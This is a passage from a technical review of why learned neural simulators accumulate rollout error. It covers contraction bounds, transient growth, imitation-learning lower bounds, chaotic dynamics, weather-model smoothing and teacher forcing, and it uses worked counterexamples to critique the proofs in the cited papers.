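G(x) = 0.8(x + r(x)), with slope 0.8(1 + r′(x)).

For r(x) = 0.01 sin(100x), the residual never exceeds 0.01, but its derivative reaches 1. The slope of G then reaches 1.6, twice the solver's slope, so the network expands some differences. It contracts everywhere only if r′ stays below 0.25.

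Etienam and colleagues set out the general conditions in their paper on the second reservoir. Theorem 2.4 assumes that the residual is exactly zero in a neighbourhood of the solver's solutions, which they acknowledge that training doesn't achieve. Proposition 2.5 allows a residual of size up to δ with a derivative of size up to δ′. If the solver contracts with factor α, the network's factor is at most

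α + Cδ′ + CC′δ

where C bounds the inverse of the derivative of R with respect to y, and C′ limits how fast the derivatives of R vary. In the one-number example, α = 0.8, C = 0.8, C′ = 0 and δ′ = 1, which gives exactly 1.6. Etienam and colleagues didn't estimate C, C′, δ or δ′ for their network, and they call the result "structural rather than certified". It can't support the Norne paper's inference that the physics penalty brought L below 1.

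The penalty limits the residual but not its derivative. When evaluated on recorded states, it depends only on the network's outputs at those states, so in the thin-data example it constrains a no more than teacher forcing does. When the residual is small, its derivative is approximately the derivative of R with respect to y multiplied by J_G − J_F. Keeping δ′ small is therefore a form of Jacobian matching. Evaluating the residual at noisy inputs would penalise this mismatch without running the solver, much as a moving target does.

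The proof of Theorem 2.4 also has gaps in its treatment of the solver, so it doesn't establish that α is below 1 for the combined pressure and saturation step. It bounds the two updates separately. For pressure, each new difference is a weighted sum of old differences, and the weights add up to less than 1 when the reservoir has an active well. For saturation, the proof gives a sum below 1 only in cells with outflow. Elsewhere the sum can equal 1, and a difference can then travel with the fluid without shrinking. Saturation also depends on pressure, and the proof leaves this dependence out of the bound. Such a dependence can stretch differences even if each part contracts by itself, as in the map that sends (u, v) to (0.5u + v, 0.5v).

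On held-out runs, the network for the second reservoir reached an R² above 0.999 for pressure and saturation. Its training combined closed-loop rollouts, noise and the physics penalty, so this score can't show whether the penalty made the network contract.

### Networks that contract by design

A constraint on the architecture holds whatever parameters training finds. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest stretch and multiplies it by a chosen limit. If the limits multiply to less than 1, the map contracts everywhere, by the earlier bound from the product of layer norms. This adds little computation, because a few matrix–vector multiplications per update estimate the largest stretch well. A network that predicts changes to the state also has to scale down the state before adding them, for example with G(x) = 0.9x + N(x), where N has a Lipschitz constant below 0.1.

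Limiting each layer's norm to 1 rules out every map that expands differences anywhere, and it can make maps that already contract shrink differences even more. The earlier pair of layers each have norm 2 but together shrink every difference to a fifth of its size. The limit halves both matrices, so the pair then shrinks every difference to a twentieth.

Nie and Suzuki argue that a uniform limit also smooths out shocks, much as extra viscosity would. Two almost identical waves can form fronts in slightly different places, and their states then differ by the full height of the jump at every point between the fronts. A network that contracts in the ordinary norm may have to blur both fronts to keep this difference small, even though a steep front doesn't by itself imply a large Jacobian.

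A contracting recurrent network can be less restrictive if it also learns the norm in which it contracts. A simple version with internal state h and outside input u is

hₙ₊₁ = tanh(W hₙ + B uₙ), with W = c D⁻¹ V D

where D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, V has norm at most 1, and c is below 1. The function tanh never stretches differences, so the network contracts with factor c when ‖Dh‖ measures the size of h. With entries 1 and 3 in D, W can be the matrix of the map (0.5u + v, 0.5v), although that matrix has an ordinary norm of 1.21. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2023) developed a more general family with guaranteed stability in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*.

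Any network of this kind still settles into a single state under constant inputs, so it can't represent a system with two stable states. *Inertial Manifold Neural Operator for Dissipative Time-Dependent Partial Differential Equations* (Xie and Rowley, 2026) builds on a weaker property, the existence of an inertial manifold. This is a finite-dimensional surface in the space of states that attracts every trajectory exponentially, though trajectories on the surface may separate from each other. The usual proof that such a surface exists requires a sufficiently large gap between two successive damping rates of the system.

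Their network describes the position on the surface with a short list of numbers h, usually 32, and keeps whatever is left of the state as a remainder w:

hₙ₊₁ = hₙ + Δt f(hₙ), wₙ₊₁ = Q(wₙ, hₙ₊₁), x̂ₙ = S(hₙ) + wₙ

Here f, Q and S are learned, and S maps h to a full state. An optional penalty trains S(hₙ) alone to approximate the recorded state, with a weight that grows over the rollout because the remainder should fade. The design encodes the structure of an inertial manifold, but Q is an unconstrained Fourier network, so the architecture does not guarantee that the remainder fades and the state contracts towards the manifold.

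The table gives relative errors in percent over 40-step rollouts. Xie and Rowley trained all the networks in closed loop over the same 40 steps. In the nonlocal Burgers equation, the wave's speed depends on the whole state.

| System | Fourier network | Recurrent operator (RNO) | Inertial-manifold network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers equation, viscosity 0.01 | 67.4 | 1.80 | 0.85 |
| Nonlocal Burgers equation with forcing | 26.7 | 2.36 | 1.00 |
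| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, not chaotic | 87.7 | 2.19 | 0.84 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, chaotic | 94.2 | 14.0 | 35.6 |

The Fourier network's training was unstable at this length, so the recurrent operator is the fairer comparison. The inertial-manifold network had smaller errors in the first three cases, with about 14 to 21% fewer parameters. The forced nonlocal equation has two stable states, so runs of h ended in two different places.

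These figures are for networks trained without the optional penalty, which is meant to encode attraction to the surface. Adding the penalty with a weight of 0.1 increased the error in all four cases, so it doesn't explain the gain. Xie and Rowley suggest that splitting the state into two parts may have made training easier. In the chaotic case, however, the split led to larger errors, which they attribute to inaccuracies in the approximate motion on the surface that the chaotic dynamics amplify.

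## When contraction bounds fail

The accumulated error stays at or below ε/(1 − L) if the one-step error along the true trajectory never exceeds ε and each step of the network multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L. The second condition must hold in a single norm and throughout a region around both the true and simulated trajectories. Both conditions are hard to check on a large network, so in published arguments researchers often substitute eigenvalues for stretching factors, averages for maxima, or the stability of the true system for that of the network.

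### Errors that grow before they decay

Take the linear map that sends (u, v) to (0.9u + 5v, 0.9v). Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every difference eventually dies out. But an error of 1 in v adds 5 to the error in u at the next step, and it keeps adding as it fades. After n steps the error in u is 5n × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹:

| Steps | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in u | 5 | 16.4 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 0.015 |

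The error peaks at about 19 and takes 55 steps to fall below its original size. This temporary rise is called transient growth. If the network makes the same error ε in v at every step, the error in u settles at 500ε. Using the eigenvalue as L would wrongly give a bound of 10ε.

This example doesn't contradict the contraction theorem, because the map's largest stretch in one step is 5.16, not 0.9. The repairs described for the milder example, (0.5u + v, 0.5v), also work here. Counting v fifty times as much as u gives a contraction factor of 0.951 and an error bound of about 1,030ε. Treating 100 steps as one block gives a bound of about 509ε. Both bounds are valid, but neither reduces the error itself.

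Eigenvalues are a reliable guide to error growth only for normal matrices, which satisfy AᵀA = AAᵀ. A normal matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, so the most it can stretch a vector equals the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and it can't produce transient growth.

### Penalising transient growth

Pervez and Locatello (2026), in *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, train networks towards normal Jacobians. They add two penalties to the one-step loss, each estimated with a random vector v:

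- ‖JᵀJv − JJᵀv‖², which is zero on average only if the Jacobian J is normal;
- ‖J′Jv − JJ′v‖², where J′ is the Jacobian at another state, usually the next one. It is zero on average only if the two matrices commute, meaning that their order makes no difference to the product.

J is the Jacobian of the map from one compressed internal state of the network to the next. The penalties increase training time by roughly 20 to 30% but do not slow rollouts.

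One test used the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water. The networks trained on 200-step recordings of a single pulse, and the test runs contained up to three pulses. PDE-Refiner, the comparison method, refines each prediction repeatedly, using five network evaluations per step. The table gives the normalised squared error.

| Step | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
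| Plain network | 0.0002 | 0.021 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| PDE-Refiner | 0.0038 | 0.011 | 0.066 | 0.38 |
| Network with both penalties | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.061 |

The penalties made the error 80 times larger at step 50 but 30 times smaller at step 5,000. A Fourier network showed the same reversal on single pulses. Without the penalties, its one-step squared error was less than a quarter of its value with them, but its rollout error reached 0.31 by step 200, compared with about 0.0015 when the penalties were used.

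For a two-dimensional flow on a rotating planet, the error after 199 steps fell from 6.0 to 0.67 times the flow's variability. The one-step error also fell, from 0.0040 to 0.0028, so weaker amplification doesn't account for the whole improvement.

Pervez and Locatello also fine-tuned FourCastNet, a pretrained weather model, on three years of its own training data. For temperature near the ground in 2018, the ten-day error was 7.5 degrees for the original model, 16.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.5 after fine-tuning with the penalties. The 2019 figures were similar. At five days, the penalised model was slightly worse than the original. Its ten-day errors in 2018 for wind, temperature and pressure patterns higher in the atmosphere were within 3% of the original's.

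The results are encouraging, but the accompanying theorem doesn't explain them. It assumes that every Jacobian has norm at most α < 1. A product of n such matrices has norm at most αⁿ, so the assumption rules out transient growth. The paper states this inequality but later remarks that the norm of such a product can far exceed αⁿ, which is impossible.

Contrary to another remark, products of normal matrices must shrink at least as fast as their eigenvalues imply, because each matrix's norm equals its largest absolute eigenvalue and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. Normality alone is therefore enough to guarantee this rate, and the theorem gives no reason for the second penalty. The error formula behind the analysis also omits the new error at each step. Since a rollout starts from a true state, the formula would give zero error throughout.

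Smaller Jacobians may explain part of the gain. Multiplying all the Jacobians by c multiplies both penalties by c⁴, so a network can lower them by responding less to its input, as under an ordinary Jacobian penalty. However, a Jacobian of 1.1 times the identity is normal and commutes with every matrix, so it incurs no penalty even though it amplifies every error. The main experiments compare networks trained with both penalties to networks trained with neither. Adding networks trained with an ordinary Jacobian penalty to the comparison would show whether normality itself matters.

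### Stable steps in an unstable order

The Jacobian of a nonlinear simulator changes along the rollout, so the eigenvalues at each step don't determine whether errors grow or shrink, even in the long run. Suppose a simulator alternates between the matrix A, with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and its transpose Aᵀ. All the eigenvalues of both matrices are 0.5, and ten applications of either one alone shrink every error to at most 4% of its size. Alternating them multiplies the fastest-growing error by about 4.5 every two steps, or about 1,800 over ten steps, and the growth continues indefinitely. This happens because A doubles an error in the second coordinate and carries it to the first, and Aᵀ doubles it again and carries it back.

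A simulator might behave like this if its inputs switch between two settings, as when a well opens and closes or a robot shifts its weight from one pair of feet to the other.

Each of the two matrices contracts in some norm. If v counts four times as much as u, A has a factor of 0.81, and Aᵀ has the same factor if u counts four times as much as v. But in A's norm, Aᵀ stretches some differences eightfold. Finding a separate norm for each Jacobian, with nothing to connect them, therefore proves nothing about the rollout. If both matrices had contracted in one shared norm with factor L, ten steps in any order would have multiplied a difference by at most L¹⁰ in that norm. A metric that varies with the state also works, because its condition compares lengths before and after each step.

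The ordered product of Jacobians from the earlier error formula would show the growth in both examples above. *Analysis of Error Propagation in Autoencoder-Based Reduced-Order Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) computes this product along the recorded trajectory for networks that advance a compressed state.

### An average gain below 1

To explain the benefit of closed-loop training, Etienam and colleagues assume in the Norne paper that such training keeps the norm of the network's Jacobian, averaged over the predicted states at each step, at or below some L̃ smaller than the global Lipschitz constant L (Assumption 5.3). They conclude that if L̃ is below 1, the average error of a rollout from a true state is at most ε/(1 − L̃) (Proposition 5.4).

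Suppose that in half of the runs every step multiplies the error by 0.2, and in the other half by 1.6, perhaps because the rock differs. The average gain is 0.9 at every step, so the assumption holds with L̃ = 0.9 and L = 1.6. An initial error of 1 in every run should then shrink to 0.35 on average over ten steps. In fact the average grows to

(0.2¹⁰ + 1.6¹⁰)/2 ≈ 55.

If the runs start from true states and make an error of ε at every step, the proposition implies that the average error is at most 10ε. The actual average first exceeds this bound at the sixth step and reaches 91ε at the tenth.

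The proof wrongly replaces the average of gain times error with the product of their averages. This would be valid if the gain were unrelated to the size of the error. If every run drew a new gain at each step, 0.2 or 1.6 with equal probability, the average error would indeed fall to 0.35. But a run that has amplified its errors so far is probably in conditions where it will keep amplifying them. The average gain given the run's history therefore has to stay below 1, which for a deterministic simulator means that the bound must hold in every run. The truncation theorem in the same paper has the same gap.

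The assumption also covers the Jacobian only at the predicted state, but the change in the error depends on the slopes all the way from the true state to the predicted one. For example, suppose a one-dimensional map G has slope 5 between 0.4 and 0.5 and slope 0.5 everywhere else. If the true state is 0.3 and the prediction is 0.6, the slope is 0.5 at both, but applying G once increases the distance between them from 0.3 to 0.6. A grid cell's response to an arriving gas front may well have such a steep section.

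Etienam and colleagues then divide the closed-loop bound by the teacher-forcing bound and note that the ratio tends to zero as the rollout gets longer. This ratio compares upper bounds, not the errors of two networks, and it uses the same ε in both bounds even though closed-loop training often raises the one-step error. Their later reservoir paper uses a Lipschitz constant on a tube, which covers the states in between, but its condition for staying inside the tube still relies on averages.

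### Contraction between distant states only

Theorem 6.5 of the Norne paper is the source of the claim that a physics penalty makes the network contract. It bounds the norm of the learned Jacobian by

ρ_F + C/√λ,

where ρ_F is the contraction factor of the true map, λ is the weight of the penalty and C is a constant. A large enough λ would bring this below 1.

The problem is ρ_F. Etienam and colleagues assume that the true map contracts only for pairs of states more than some distance R₀ apart, and they allow a larger constant for closer pairs to accommodate sharp fronts. A Jacobian describes how the map acts on extremely close pairs, so an assumption about distant pairs can't bound it.

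For example, let

F(x) = 0.5x + 0.1 sin(20x).

The sine term can add at most 0.2 to a difference, so F maps any two numbers more than 1 apart to values at most 0.7 times as far apart. However, the slope of F at x = 0 is 2.5. Suppose the true state stays at 0 and the network is G(x) = F(x) + 0.001, which has the same Jacobian as F everywhere. With ρ_F = 0.7, the theorem and its corollary would limit the rollout error to 0.0033, but the error reaches 0.127 at the sixth step.

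Contraction between distant states still prevents divergence. In this example the new error is at most 0.201 plus half the old error, so it can never exceed 0.402. But making the network more accurate barely lowers this bound, which stays near 0.4 even as ε goes to zero.

The proof has other gaps. It uses Weyl's inequality to conclude that a small change in the Jacobian changes its largest eigenvalue only slightly, but that inequality applies to symmetric matrices, and a reservoir's Jacobian generally isn't symmetric. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 100) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues at 0.5, and changing the zero to 0.01 moves one of them to 1.5. The proof also derives a bound at every state from only the average squared residual. Finally, it infers the size of the residual's derivative from the size of the residual, and the sine example in the discussion of physics penalties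 shows that this inference is invalid.

Even if the theorem were correct, it would require λ to be at least (C/(1 − ρ_F))². The second reservoir used λ = 10⁻⁶. With ρ_F = 0.9, that value would be large enough only if C were at most 0.0001, and neither paper estimates C.

### Leaving the region where the bound holds

A contraction bound on a tube around the true trajectory holds only while the rollout stays inside the tube, and a single bad step can push it out. Suppose the true state stays at 0, and the learned map is G(x) = 0.9x + 0.01 for x between −0.2 and 0.2 and has slope 1.5 outside that range. The rollout settles at an error of 0.1, well inside the tube of radius 0.2.

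If an unusual input now adds 0.15 to one prediction, the error jumps to 0.25. Any error above 0.22 is too large for this network to recover from, and the excess over 0.22 grows by half at every step. Ten steps later, the error is about 1.95.

Tests could easily miss this danger. If the bad step occurs once in 1,000, it raises the average one-step error by only 1.5%, from 0.01 to 0.01015. A product of Jacobians along the true trajectory wouldn't reveal it either, since the slope there is always 0.9. The theorem uses the largest one-step error, and 0.16 would correctly fail the tube condition. For rare disturbances, a less pessimistic check adds the largest plausible jump to the usual ceiling and tests whether the network still contracts at that distance.

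An ε measured on test recordings can also be too small for a new run. This bound requires ε to hold only at the true states of that run, but a reservoir with a new well schedule, or a robot under a new control policy, may pass through states that the recordings don't contain. The error at those states can exceed every error in the test set, even if the simulator contracts everywhere.

Neither a low ε nor a bound on L is enough on its own to keep rollout error small. Bangera and Gupta trained a network on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation with a one-step error of 0.4%, and its normalised rollout error passed 0.5 within four steps. If the one-step error stays at 0.4% along the true trajectory and both figures use the same scale, L must be at least 4.6 for the error to grow this fast. Bangera and Gupta also cite an earlier study in which several networks trained with a Jacobian-based loss still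 became unstable because the new error at each step remained large. Some of Singh's robot networks also produced poor forecasts despite growth rates at or below zero.

### When the true system is stable and the learned one is not

A network trained on a stable system can itself be unstable. The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues shows that errors in imitation learning can grow exponentially even when the system is stable both by itself and under the expert's control. Their definition of stability is strict. If two runs start a distance s apart and receive the same control inputs, their distance after t steps is at most Cρᵗs, with ρ below 1, and the effect of any difference in the inputs fades at the same rate.

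The core of the proof is a pair of linear systems with two state components. In each, the next state is a matrix times the present state plus the control input. For one choice of their parameter, the matrices and the expert's responses are:

| | Matrix rows | Eigenvalues | Expert's control input at (u, v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | (1.4, 0.6), (−0.6, 0.2) | 0.8, 0.8 | (−1.4u − 0.6v, 0.6u) |
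| System 2 | (−0.9, 0.6), (0, 0.2) | −0.9, 0.2 | (0.9u − 0.6v, 0) |

If every recording starts with u = 0, the two cases produce identical recordings. The expert applies (−0.6v, 0), u stays at zero and v shrinks to a fifth of its previous value at each step. The learner can copy the response to v, but the recordings contain no evidence about the response to u.

Suppose the learned policy adds au to the first component of the control input. Each step then multiplies an error in u by 1.4 + a in system 1 and by −0.9 + a in system 2. System 1 is stable only if a lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and system 2 only if a lies between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a stabilizes both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, gives a factor of magnitude 1.15 in each system, which multiplies an error by about 1,080 over 50 steps. Applying no control would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate the expert.

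To push u away from zero, the full construction adds a separate region of the state space where the expert follows a complicated curve that no finite number of recordings determines exactly. The learner's small error there moves the state in the direction of u, and the instability then amplifies this displacement.

From these pieces, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for every learning method of a certain kind, there is a system in their family on which the expected extra cost over T steps is at least a constant times

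min(1.05ᵀ ε_N, 1/(ML²)).

Here ε_N is an error that a suitable method can achieve on the expert's states with N recordings, L is the Lipschitz constant of the learned policy, and M limits how fast the policy's slope changes. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The second term caps this growth, and the cap is lower for policies whose slope may change abruptly.

The result assumes that the learner doesn't know the system's equations and can't experiment with the system. It also assumes that the learned policy is smooth, responds only to the current state, and has no randomness that depends on that state. This particular construction no longer works if any one of the restrictions on the policy is dropped. For example, suppose the state is a single number, and each step multiplies it by either 2 or −2, with the sign unknown, before adding the control input. A policy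 that alternates between subtracting and adding twice the state, and so depends on the time step as well as the state, reaches zero within two steps whichever sign is right.

A further theorem covers a system that is stable only under the expert's control. The lower bound then grows as 2ᵀ, up to a constant cap, and applies to every policy, including those that are irregular, random or dependent on the past. For this theorem, the state must have enough components, about 43 for a horizon of 100 steps.

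In simulations of the first construction, the learned policy controlled the system worse as training went on, even though its error on held-out recordings fell. Random control inputs did better than all the learned policies because the system damped the inputs' effects.

### What carries over to a simulator

A simulator running by itself fits this framework if the control input is the next state, so that the system is f(x, u) = u, the expert is the true map F and the learned policy is G. But this f is known, and the lower bound for stable systems assumes that it is unknown. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a learner who knows the system can limit the search to policies that keep it stable, which for a simulator are the contracting maps. If F contracts, it is one of these maps and fits the recordings. Any contracting map that fits the true trajectory to within ε has a rollout error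 of at most ε/(1 − L).

The exponential lower bound therefore doesn't show that learned simulators of stable systems must fail, though the mechanism behind it also applies to them. In the thin-data example, the recordings left the factor a undetermined. Unlike in the control problem, a safe choice existed, because any value between −1 and 1 would have kept the error bounded, but ordinary one-step training doesn't favor those values.

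Simchowitz and colleagues' positive result, that well-spread data prevent exponential error growth, holds even when the system is known, so it applies to simulators too. If F is stable in their sense, both maps are smooth and bounded, and the one-step error is small enough, the bound on the total rollout error grows only in proportion to T. However, the recorded states must have a smooth probability density over the whole state space, and solver states tend to gather near a much smaller set. The bound also grows with the square of the number of state components, and for Norne that square is about 10¹¹.

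The lower bound applies in full again when someone uses the simulator to train a policy for the real system. It covers every method that learns a smooth, memoryless policy only from the expert's recordings, including methods that first fit a simulator to the recordings and then optimise the policy inside it. If the recordings come from system 2 but the network has learned system 1, which fits them equally well, the policy with a = −1.4 removes an error in u in one simulated step but multiplies it by −2.3 at every step in the real system.

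## Chaotic and transport systems, where errors should not shrink

A contracting network can accurately model only a system that brings states together, and many systems don't. A wave that travels without friction preserves the differences between states, and a chaotic system such as the atmosphere makes small differences grow. A network with L well below 1 models these systems incorrectly, even though its rollouts look stable.

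### Motion without damping

Suppose a pulse travels along a line of grid cells, one cell per step, without changing shape. The true map F shifts every state by one cell and leaves the distance between any two states unchanged. A network that shifts the pulse correctly but multiplies its height by 0.99 at each step is a contraction with L = 0.99. Its one-step error is at most 1% of the pulse's original size, so the error ceiling ε/(1 − L) equals the full size of the pulse. The rollout error stays below this ceiling, even though less than 1% of the pulse is left after 500 steps.

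No contracting network can have a much lower ceiling here. Take two states a distance D apart, and let ε bound the one-step error at both. F keeps them D apart, while G brings them to within LD of each other. By the triangle inequality,

D ≤ ε + LD + ε, and therefore ε/(1 − L) ≥ D/2.

The ceiling is at least half the distance between the two most different states that the network has to simulate.

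A network can also preserve the pulse but get its speed slightly wrong. If the pulse moves 1.01 cells per step instead of 1, it is one cell too far along after 100 steps and ten cells too far after 1,000. The rollout error grows in proportion to this displacement until the true and predicted pulses no longer overlap, then stays at √2 times the pulse's norm. A forecast with no pulse would have an error equal to the pulse's norm, so it has a lower error in the ordinary norm than a forecast with the right pulse in the wrong place.

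Displacement grows faster when speed depends on the state, as in shallow water, where taller pulses move faster. If a height error h changes the speed by kh, the displacement after n steps is khn. If each step adds a new height error ε, the displacement is about kεn²/2. This growth is still much slower than exponential. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, prove that any growth of small differences is also slower than exponential in recurrent networks in quasi-periodic motion, which combines oscillations whose periods have no common multiple.

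Small networks can do well on these systems. On a benchmark dominated by acoustic waves, Sankaran and colleagues report a long-range error of 0.027 for WaveLiT after training on rollouts, compared with 0.056 for the much larger Walrus. They attribute their long-range successes to L being at most 1 in those systems.

### The lower limit on stretching in chaos

A chaotic system keeps its states within a bounded region, but nearby states separate exponentially on average, so its growth rate λ is positive. Over n steps, the largest stretch is roughly e^(λnΔt), and it can't exceed Lⁿ. Any map with this growth rate therefore has

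L ≥ e^(λΔt) > 1.

A weighted norm doesn't help, because it changes the measured size of a difference by at most a fixed factor, which exponential growth soon exceeds. Treating several steps as one doesn't help either, since k steps must stretch some differences by about e^(λkΔt).

For the Lorenz 63 system, Nayanananda and Xie (2026), in *Rollout Scheduling for Chaotic Neural ODEs*, estimate λ at 0.907 per time unit. An error of 0.001 in the starting state then reaches 10, about the typical spread of the system's states, after

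ln(10/0.001)/0.907 ≈ 10.2 time units.

This holds even for a perfect model. Making the starting state ten times more accurate extends the useful forecast by only 2.5 time units. The calculation uses an average error growth rate, but the actual rate depends strongly on the starting state. Over about half a time unit, the growth rates that Nayanananda and Xie measured had a standard deviation of 75% of their mean.

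Training on rollouts can produce a network with L below e^(λΔt), but such a network no longer has the same chaotic dynamics as the system. Sankaran and colleagues conclude that this training can't push L below e^(λΔt), which is true only of networks that reproduce the system's growth rate.

### Separating fixable from unfixable error

Parthipan and colleagues define error accumulation in a way that leaves out errors no model could avoid. Let p_sim be the probability distribution of the simulator's state at time t, given the recorded starting data, and p_true the distribution of the real state given the same data. Their measure is

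A(t) = average over starting data of KL(p_sim ‖ p_true),

and error accumulation over a period is the growth of A(t) during it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p_sim/p_true) over states drawn from the simulator. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

The order of the two distributions matters. If both are normal with the same mean, a simulator with twice the true spread scores 0.81 and one with half the true spread scores 0.32. Producing states that the real system would almost never reach therefore raises the score more than missing states that the real system could reach.

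Since p_true is unknown, Parthipan and colleagues use their direct forecasting model in its place. Chaos and missing variables limit both this model and the simulator, so if the direct model does better, the simulator's extra error is potentially fixable.

They illustrate the measure with a deliberately bad simulator of Lorenz 96, a larger chaotic system, that adds an independent random number to each variable at every step. The average of many such runs stays near the starting value, so the error of the average forecast does not show the failure. Their reference is the system's long-run range, a normal distribution with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 6.25. For a variable that starts at 2.5, A(t) is 0.31 after 100 steps and 3.5 after 400.

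The example also shows that A(t) depends heavily on the reference. After one step, A(t) is 1.35 because the reference ignores the starting state, even though a narrow forecast is appropriate so soon after the start. The measure also needs random steps or a range of starting states. A deterministic simulator that starts from one exact state predicts a single state, so the divergence is infinite or undefined however small the error.

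### Why long training rollouts blur forecasts

Closed-loop training with a squared loss penalises unfixable error too, and a network can reduce that part of the loss by predicting less variation. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive the effect for one variable. Let the true value have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the forecast have mean 0, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

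σ² + 1 − 2σρ,

which is smallest at σ = ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Best spread σ | Error with realistic spread (σ = 1) | Error with best spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.99 |

Meteorologists call the cause a double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place has two errors, one where it predicts the storm and one where the storm occurs, while a forecast that omits the storm has only the second.

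If the starting state were exact and complete and the model perfect, ρ would be 1 at every horizon of a deterministic system, and the squared loss would not favour smoothing. In practice the recorded state is uncertain and leaves out fine detail, so many futures are consistent with it. Chaos drives these futures apart, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is their average. The squared loss also favours smoothing when a network can't represent F exactly, because the network's own errors lower ρ. Longer training rollouts favour more smoothing because they include times with lower ρ. A simulator that applies the same map at every step can smooth by damping fine detail a little each time; a factor of 0.9 per step leaves 28% after 12 steps.

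Subich and colleagues observed this in GraphCast, Google DeepMind's learned weather model, which forecasts in six-hour steps. They followed temperature patterns with wavelengths of about 400 km while training a coarse version of the model. The strength of the predicted patterns closely tracked their correlation with the truth, as the formula predicts. Smoothing at the longer forecast times increased when training moved from single steps to rollouts of up to 12 steps.

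Their remedy changes the loss so that it scores the strength of a pattern separately from its correlation with the truth. In the one-variable case, the new loss is

(σ − 1)² + 2 max(σ², 1)(1 − ρ).

For any ρ below 1, this is smallest at σ = 1, so weakening patterns that the network can't place correctly doesn't reduce the loss. Subich and colleagues fine-tuned GraphCast with this loss, again on rollouts of up to 12 steps. The finest scale the model represents realistically fell from 1,250 km to 160 km, and its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength improved. The formula above implies that a realistic spread raises ordinary squared error above its minimum when ρ is below 1.

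### Weather models without the butterfly effect

Learned weather models also respond unusually weakly to tiny changes in the initial state. In the atmosphere, small motions change much faster than large ones, so smaller initial errors grow faster. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it means that each further improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less. Lorenz 63 is chaotic but doesn't have this range of small, fast motions and large, slow ones, so its small errors all grow at the same average rate.

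Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, compared ensembles of forecasts from slightly different starting states. In physics-based models, the smallest initial differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the learned models they trained, including a generative one, the growth rate didn't depend on the size of the difference. For larger initial differences, the learned and physics-based models behaved similarly. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) cites related evidence that GenCast, a generative weather model, appears to underestimate growth at the very largest and smallest scales.

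Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing error growth to training data that omit small and fast motions. They tested this on a version of Lorenz 96 with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, using networks with the same design and squared loss. Networks trained on complete data reproduced the fast error growth. In a network trained only on the slow variables, sampled every ten solver steps, errors grew at about one eighth of the correct rate. Its forecasts of those variables were still about seven times more accurate than those of the network trained on complete data.

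This result qualifies the lower limit on stretching, which applies to a map of the complete state. A network trained on incomplete data can learn the average effect of the missing variables without reproducing their rapid error growth. It may then forecast the large scales better, but ensembles started from tiny initial differences will underestimate the uncertainty.

The four official networks of Pangu-Weather, another learned weather model, take steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours and show the same pattern. Tiny differences grew faster in the networks with shorter steps, and forecasts remained skilful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network but 2.0 days with the 1-hour one. Part of this loss of skill may come from additional one-step errors, because the 1-hour network feeds back its output 24 times as often as the 24-hour one. The 1-hour network also produced too much variation at the smallest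 scales, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that its fast growth of differences is the true butterfly effect.

The Lorenz networks with complete data also used a squared loss, so that loss alone can't explain the missing growth. The experiment varied the data, not the length of the training rollouts, so it is compatible with Subich and colleagues' finding that longer rollouts weaken fine patterns.

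Over much longer runs, some weather models develop too much fine detail instead of too little. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) measures variation at wavelengths below 400 km and flags a run when this variation stays above the historical maximum for more than 30 days. The paper reports that such an excess tended to precede errors at larger scales in AIFS and GraphCast, but stayed confined to small scales in two stable models, SFNO and DLESyM.

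### Teacher forcing for chaotic systems

Mikhaeil and colleagues prove that when any of the common kinds of recurrent network is chaotic, its gradients explode in long training rollouts. Their remedy, sparse teacher forcing, feeds in the true state once every τ steps and the network's own predictions in between. Each true state brings the rollout back to the record and stops the gradient from going further back. They suggest

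τ = ln 2/λ,

the time in which a small difference doubles. For Lorenz 63 this is about 0.76 time units.

In their experiments, the best intervals agreed well with this formula, both for simulated systems and for temperatures recorded at a German weather station. Clipping the gradients of unforced rollouts worked much worse, as did truncated backpropagation, which cut the rollout into windows of the same length but started each one from the network's last prediction. Shortening the gradient was therefore not enough. The rollout also had to return to the true trajectory, because the network can learn little except the average from predictions that have lost all relation to their targets.

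Generalised teacher forcing, the blend of true and predicted inputs that Hess and colleagues developed from a suggestion by Doya (1992), corrects the rollout a little at every step. The next input is

(1 − α)x̂ₙ + αxₙ,

which multiplies every Jacobian in the gradient by 1 − α. If σ is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a difference in one step, then

α = 1 − 1/σ

keeps every product of these Jacobians at or below 1. For σ = 1.25, α is 0.2. The forcing applies only during training, so the finished network can still stretch differences by up to 1.25 per step and remain chaotic.

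This choice of α can be larger than necessary because it depends on the greatest possible stretch. If σ is 2 but differences typically grow by 2% per step, α is 0.5 and the typical factor in the gradient is 0.51. After ten steps, about 0.1% of the gradient remains, so the network learns almost nothing about slower effects. Hess and colleagues also adjust α during training, using the Jacobians along the forced trajectory.

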